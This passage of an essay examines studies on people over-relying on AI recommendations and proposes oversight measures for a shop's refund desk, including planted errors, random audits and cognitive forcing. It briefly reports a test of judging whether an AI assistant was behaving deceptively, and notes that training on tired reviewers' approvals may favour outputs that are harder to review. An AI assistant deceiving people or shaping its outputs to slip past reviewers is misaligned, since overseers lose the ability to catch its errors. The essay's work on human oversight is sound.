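In the first experiment, another group, who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, misclassified 20% of these pictures. This did not differ significantly from the result for students who read that the error rate was 20%, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

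The third experiment is the most informative because it shows how well people did without AI. They found the task easy, but people with AI made about eight times as many errors on these pictures, and the warning did not significantly reduce those errors.

When the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group still misclassified 15% of such pictures and the unwarned group 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to learn the AI's mistake, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people without AI. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, which weakens their conclusion.

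In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants given AI recommendations said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. On average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but a reviewer can know the error rate without knowing which recommendations are wrong.

Warnings did not lead people to reject more good advice in the first experiment, but the task was so easy that they had little reason to reject it. On harder tasks, a warning can make people reject too much good advice, as happened when people learned that an AI's confidence figures were unreliable. A specific warning, such as "This ranker misses refunds made by bank transfer", would probably help the shop more because it gives the worker something to check.

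### Answering part of the question

A reviewer might defer less if she answered a narrow question instead of judging a finished answer. Xu and colleagues tested this on the same 122 difficult questions they used in their trial of two suggested answers. The model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. It then gave people the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, roughly a fifth of the total, and combined their answers with its own into a final answer.

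The final answers were right 26% of the time, compared with 28% for people without help. Unlike the two suggested answers, the method did not noticeably favour cases where the AI had been right by itself, but it also didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether the AI had been right or wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the interface inconsistently. In one passage, people answer the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but in another they see its proposed answers. We therefore can't tell from this result what effect hiding the answers has.

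Results differed widely between tasks. When a question required several facts that people could look up separately, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. This comparison covers only 20 questions. The method also beat unaided people on questions about long stories, but the model answered almost all of those subtasks itself, so the improvement mostly reflects the model's own ability.

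On 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, the method got none right, while the majority of unaided people got nine right. The model divided the conversations by their surface content, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks involved checking whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

A shop could make the same mistake if its software shows the worker only two questions, whether the order has been refunded and whether the policy covers cracked tanks. She may then never report the electric shock mentioned in the last line of the complaint. At least one question should therefore come from outside the ranker, such as "Does this message raise anything else the shop should act on?"

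### Evidence that is easy to check

An interface can make checking easier instead of making the reviewer work harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Cohen and colleagues' other experiments show how much this may depend on the task. In one, 80 students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test, each with one of four kinds of support. The AI answered six of the ten correctly.

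| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, students followed a larger share of its right answers and corrected a larger share of its wrong ones, so the explanations helped them tell the two apart rather than just trust the AI more. These students also scored higher than the AI's own 60%, but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

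By contrast, in a similar experiment with visual puzzles and 100 students, no kind of support significantly improved on showing the AI's answer alone. Students corrected 16% of the AI's errors when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, but even this gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.055 for the comparison across all formats). In the study with 27 students, adding an explanation after the AI's answer raised confidence but not accuracy.

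Perhaps students can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The experiments also differed in their models and the quality of their explanations, and each kind of support had only 20 students, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results. The type of task is still a reasonable guide for design. If a refund depends on a clause in the policy, the worker should see the clause, and if it depends on a cracked tank, she should see the photograph.

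The interface could go further and show the evidence without a verdict. *AI Watchdog* mentions a related test in which people saw only part of an AI's solution. They relied less on wrong answers than people given no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. This result gives little support for withholding information from a reviewer who could use it.

Another idea is to present the strongest case for each option. Xu and colleagues ran the closest test, in which people saw two answers with short explanations. They tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right. A shop that tried this should at least randomize the order.

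In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review AI drafts, which is closer to the refund example. For each writing task, the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

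The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no improvement. Participants still thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. For the coffee machine, the support worker could ask what must be true for a full refund to be right. One such assumption is that the shop has not already refunded the customer, which the worker can check in the order record in seconds.

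### Planted errors and random audits

An employer can't learn how well reviewers check the AI by asking how much they trust it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. In the heart-sound trial, average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the AI went from 90% right to always wrong.

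Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers catch them. In airport baggage screening, software can add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener spots it. The shop's software could likewise recommend a wrong reply for a few complaints, record whether the worker stops it, and block the reply if she doesn't. Anthropic's experiment exposed weak review by planting dangerous commands, but each session had only one, so the experiment couldn't show whether people become more careful after learning that they missed one.

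If the true catch rate is 60%, an estimate from 50 planted errors has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200, the margin is about 7. The estimate covers only the kinds of error the shop thinks to plant. A worker might stop every refund to the wrong customer and still miss every error that comes from a faulty record.

Random audits can reveal those errors if the auditor uses different evidence, such as the warehouse's own files. Suppose a worker approves 950 of 1,000 recommended replies. An auditor checks all 50 rejections and finds that 30 were justified, then checks 100 random approvals and finds four wrong replies. Scaling the sample up to all 950 approvals gives these estimates.

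| | Reply was right | Reply was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker approved | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Worker rejected | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Her estimated catch rate is 30/68, or 44%, and her false override rate is 20/932, or about 2%. But four errors in 100 approvals are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%, so her catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to 74%. Planting errors measures the catch rate more precisely with less work. The shop still needs audits to learn how often the ranker is right and to find unexpected mistakes.

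Audits can also show when automatic sending should stop. Suppose the shop checks 20 random replies a week and pauses automatic sending if at least four are wrong. If the ranker is right 95% of the time, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 63 weeks. If accuracy drops to 85%, the rule detects the problem within four weeks about 82% of the time. The physicians rarely noticed a much larger decline, partly because they didn't learn the right answers and could judge the AI only against their own opinions. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician under time pressure, because they can monitor many cases at once.

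Mitchell and colleagues also propose planted errors and audits. A reviewer who missed an error would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to satisfy a measure without doing the work. For example, a worker whose manager checks for overly short review times can leave each page open for longer.

They also describe a feedback loop that audits could interrupt. If a company treats approvals as signs of success when it trains its AI, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident replies that are easy to skim, which may make the next version harder to review. Approvals are safer as training data if the company checks them against an independent measure of quality.

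### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues' inventory also includes breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI, and rules about who may act as a reviewer. They argue that some of these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement is failing, because a scheduled break doesn't depend on her noticing that she is tired. They took most of the ideas from earlier research and added some of their own, but ran no trials. The table lists these and other organisational measures with the closest evidence from the studies already described.

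| Measure | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons equally often after acceptance and rejection | Beck and colleagues found that extra work after a rejection made people accept more figures, right and wrong | Whether equal demands improve accuracy |
| Limiting the number of decisions | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but Yan's cut from 18 prompts to ten did not raise the share of bad actions blocked | Where to set a limit for long shifts |
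| Practice without AI | Detection without AI fell after Polish clinics introduced it, for reasons that may include loss of skill | Whether regular practice prevents a decline |
| Authority to refuse | Allegheny County's workers closed about a third of "mandatory" cases with a supervisor's approval | Whether more authority would have improved their decisions |

Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, as suggested earlier for the Home Office, need not take long. If the shop asks the worker for a reason after 5% of her decisions, she writes about 50 short explanations per 1,000 complaints, mostly for approvals.

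Authority to refuse an output means little if refusing costs the worker money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving an output, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Paying a support worker a bonus for each closed complaint goes against both recommendations, even if her job description calls for independent judgement.

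An undo period helps only if somebody notices the error in time. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will probably write again, but a customer who receives $180 twice may say nothing. The shop could send the reply immediately and hold the payment for a day while software checks for an earlier refund. Because software can do this, catching the double refund on Tuesday's order should never have depended on a worker's attention. The check is an example of what Mitchell and colleagues call an "automated pre-check".

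### A new routine for the refund desk

To choose among these measures, the shop can compare their effects on each complaint. In the earlier notation, a measure is worth

(1 − *p*)*L*Δ*C* − *pM*Δ*F* − Δ*r*

per complaint, where Δ*C* and Δ*F* are the changes in the catch rate and the false override rate, and Δ*r* is the extra cost of the worker's time.

Suppose cognitive forcing affects the worker as it seemed to affect people in the meal experiment, raising her catch rate by 19 percentage points and her false override rate by 5. An extra 30 seconds of her time costs 25 cents at $30 an hour. As before, a wrong reply costs $100 and rejecting a correct one costs $20.

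| Chance that the recommended reply is right | Saved on wrong replies | Lost on right replies | Extra time | Net effect per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (difficult complaints) | $3.61 | $0.81 | $0.25 | Gains $2.55 |
| 95% | $0.95 | $0.95 | $0.25 | Loses $0.25 |
| 99% (routine complaints) | $0.19 | $0.99 | $0.25 | Loses $1.05 |

Forcing is therefore worth considering only for the difficult half. The shop can answer the routine half automatically and audit 20 replies a week. Some support for this split comes from visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. However, they tested this rule only on data they had already collected.

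For a difficult complaint, the worker would first see the full message, the customer's photographs and the relevant lines of the order record, but no label. She would pick a reply and note anything else in the message that needs action. She would then see the label. If it matched her choice, she could send the reply; otherwise she would have to consult one more source, such as the warehouse or the customer. Payments would be delayed by a day.

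The heart-sound trial is a good reason to test this routine before relying on it. The shop could randomly assign difficult complaints to the new routine or the old one and plant the same kinds of error in both. It would need about 150 planted errors under each routine to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. At 20 planted errors a week across both routines, the trial would take 15 weeks. The shop should also audit the rejected replies, because the new routine may raise the catch rate only by making the worker more suspicious.
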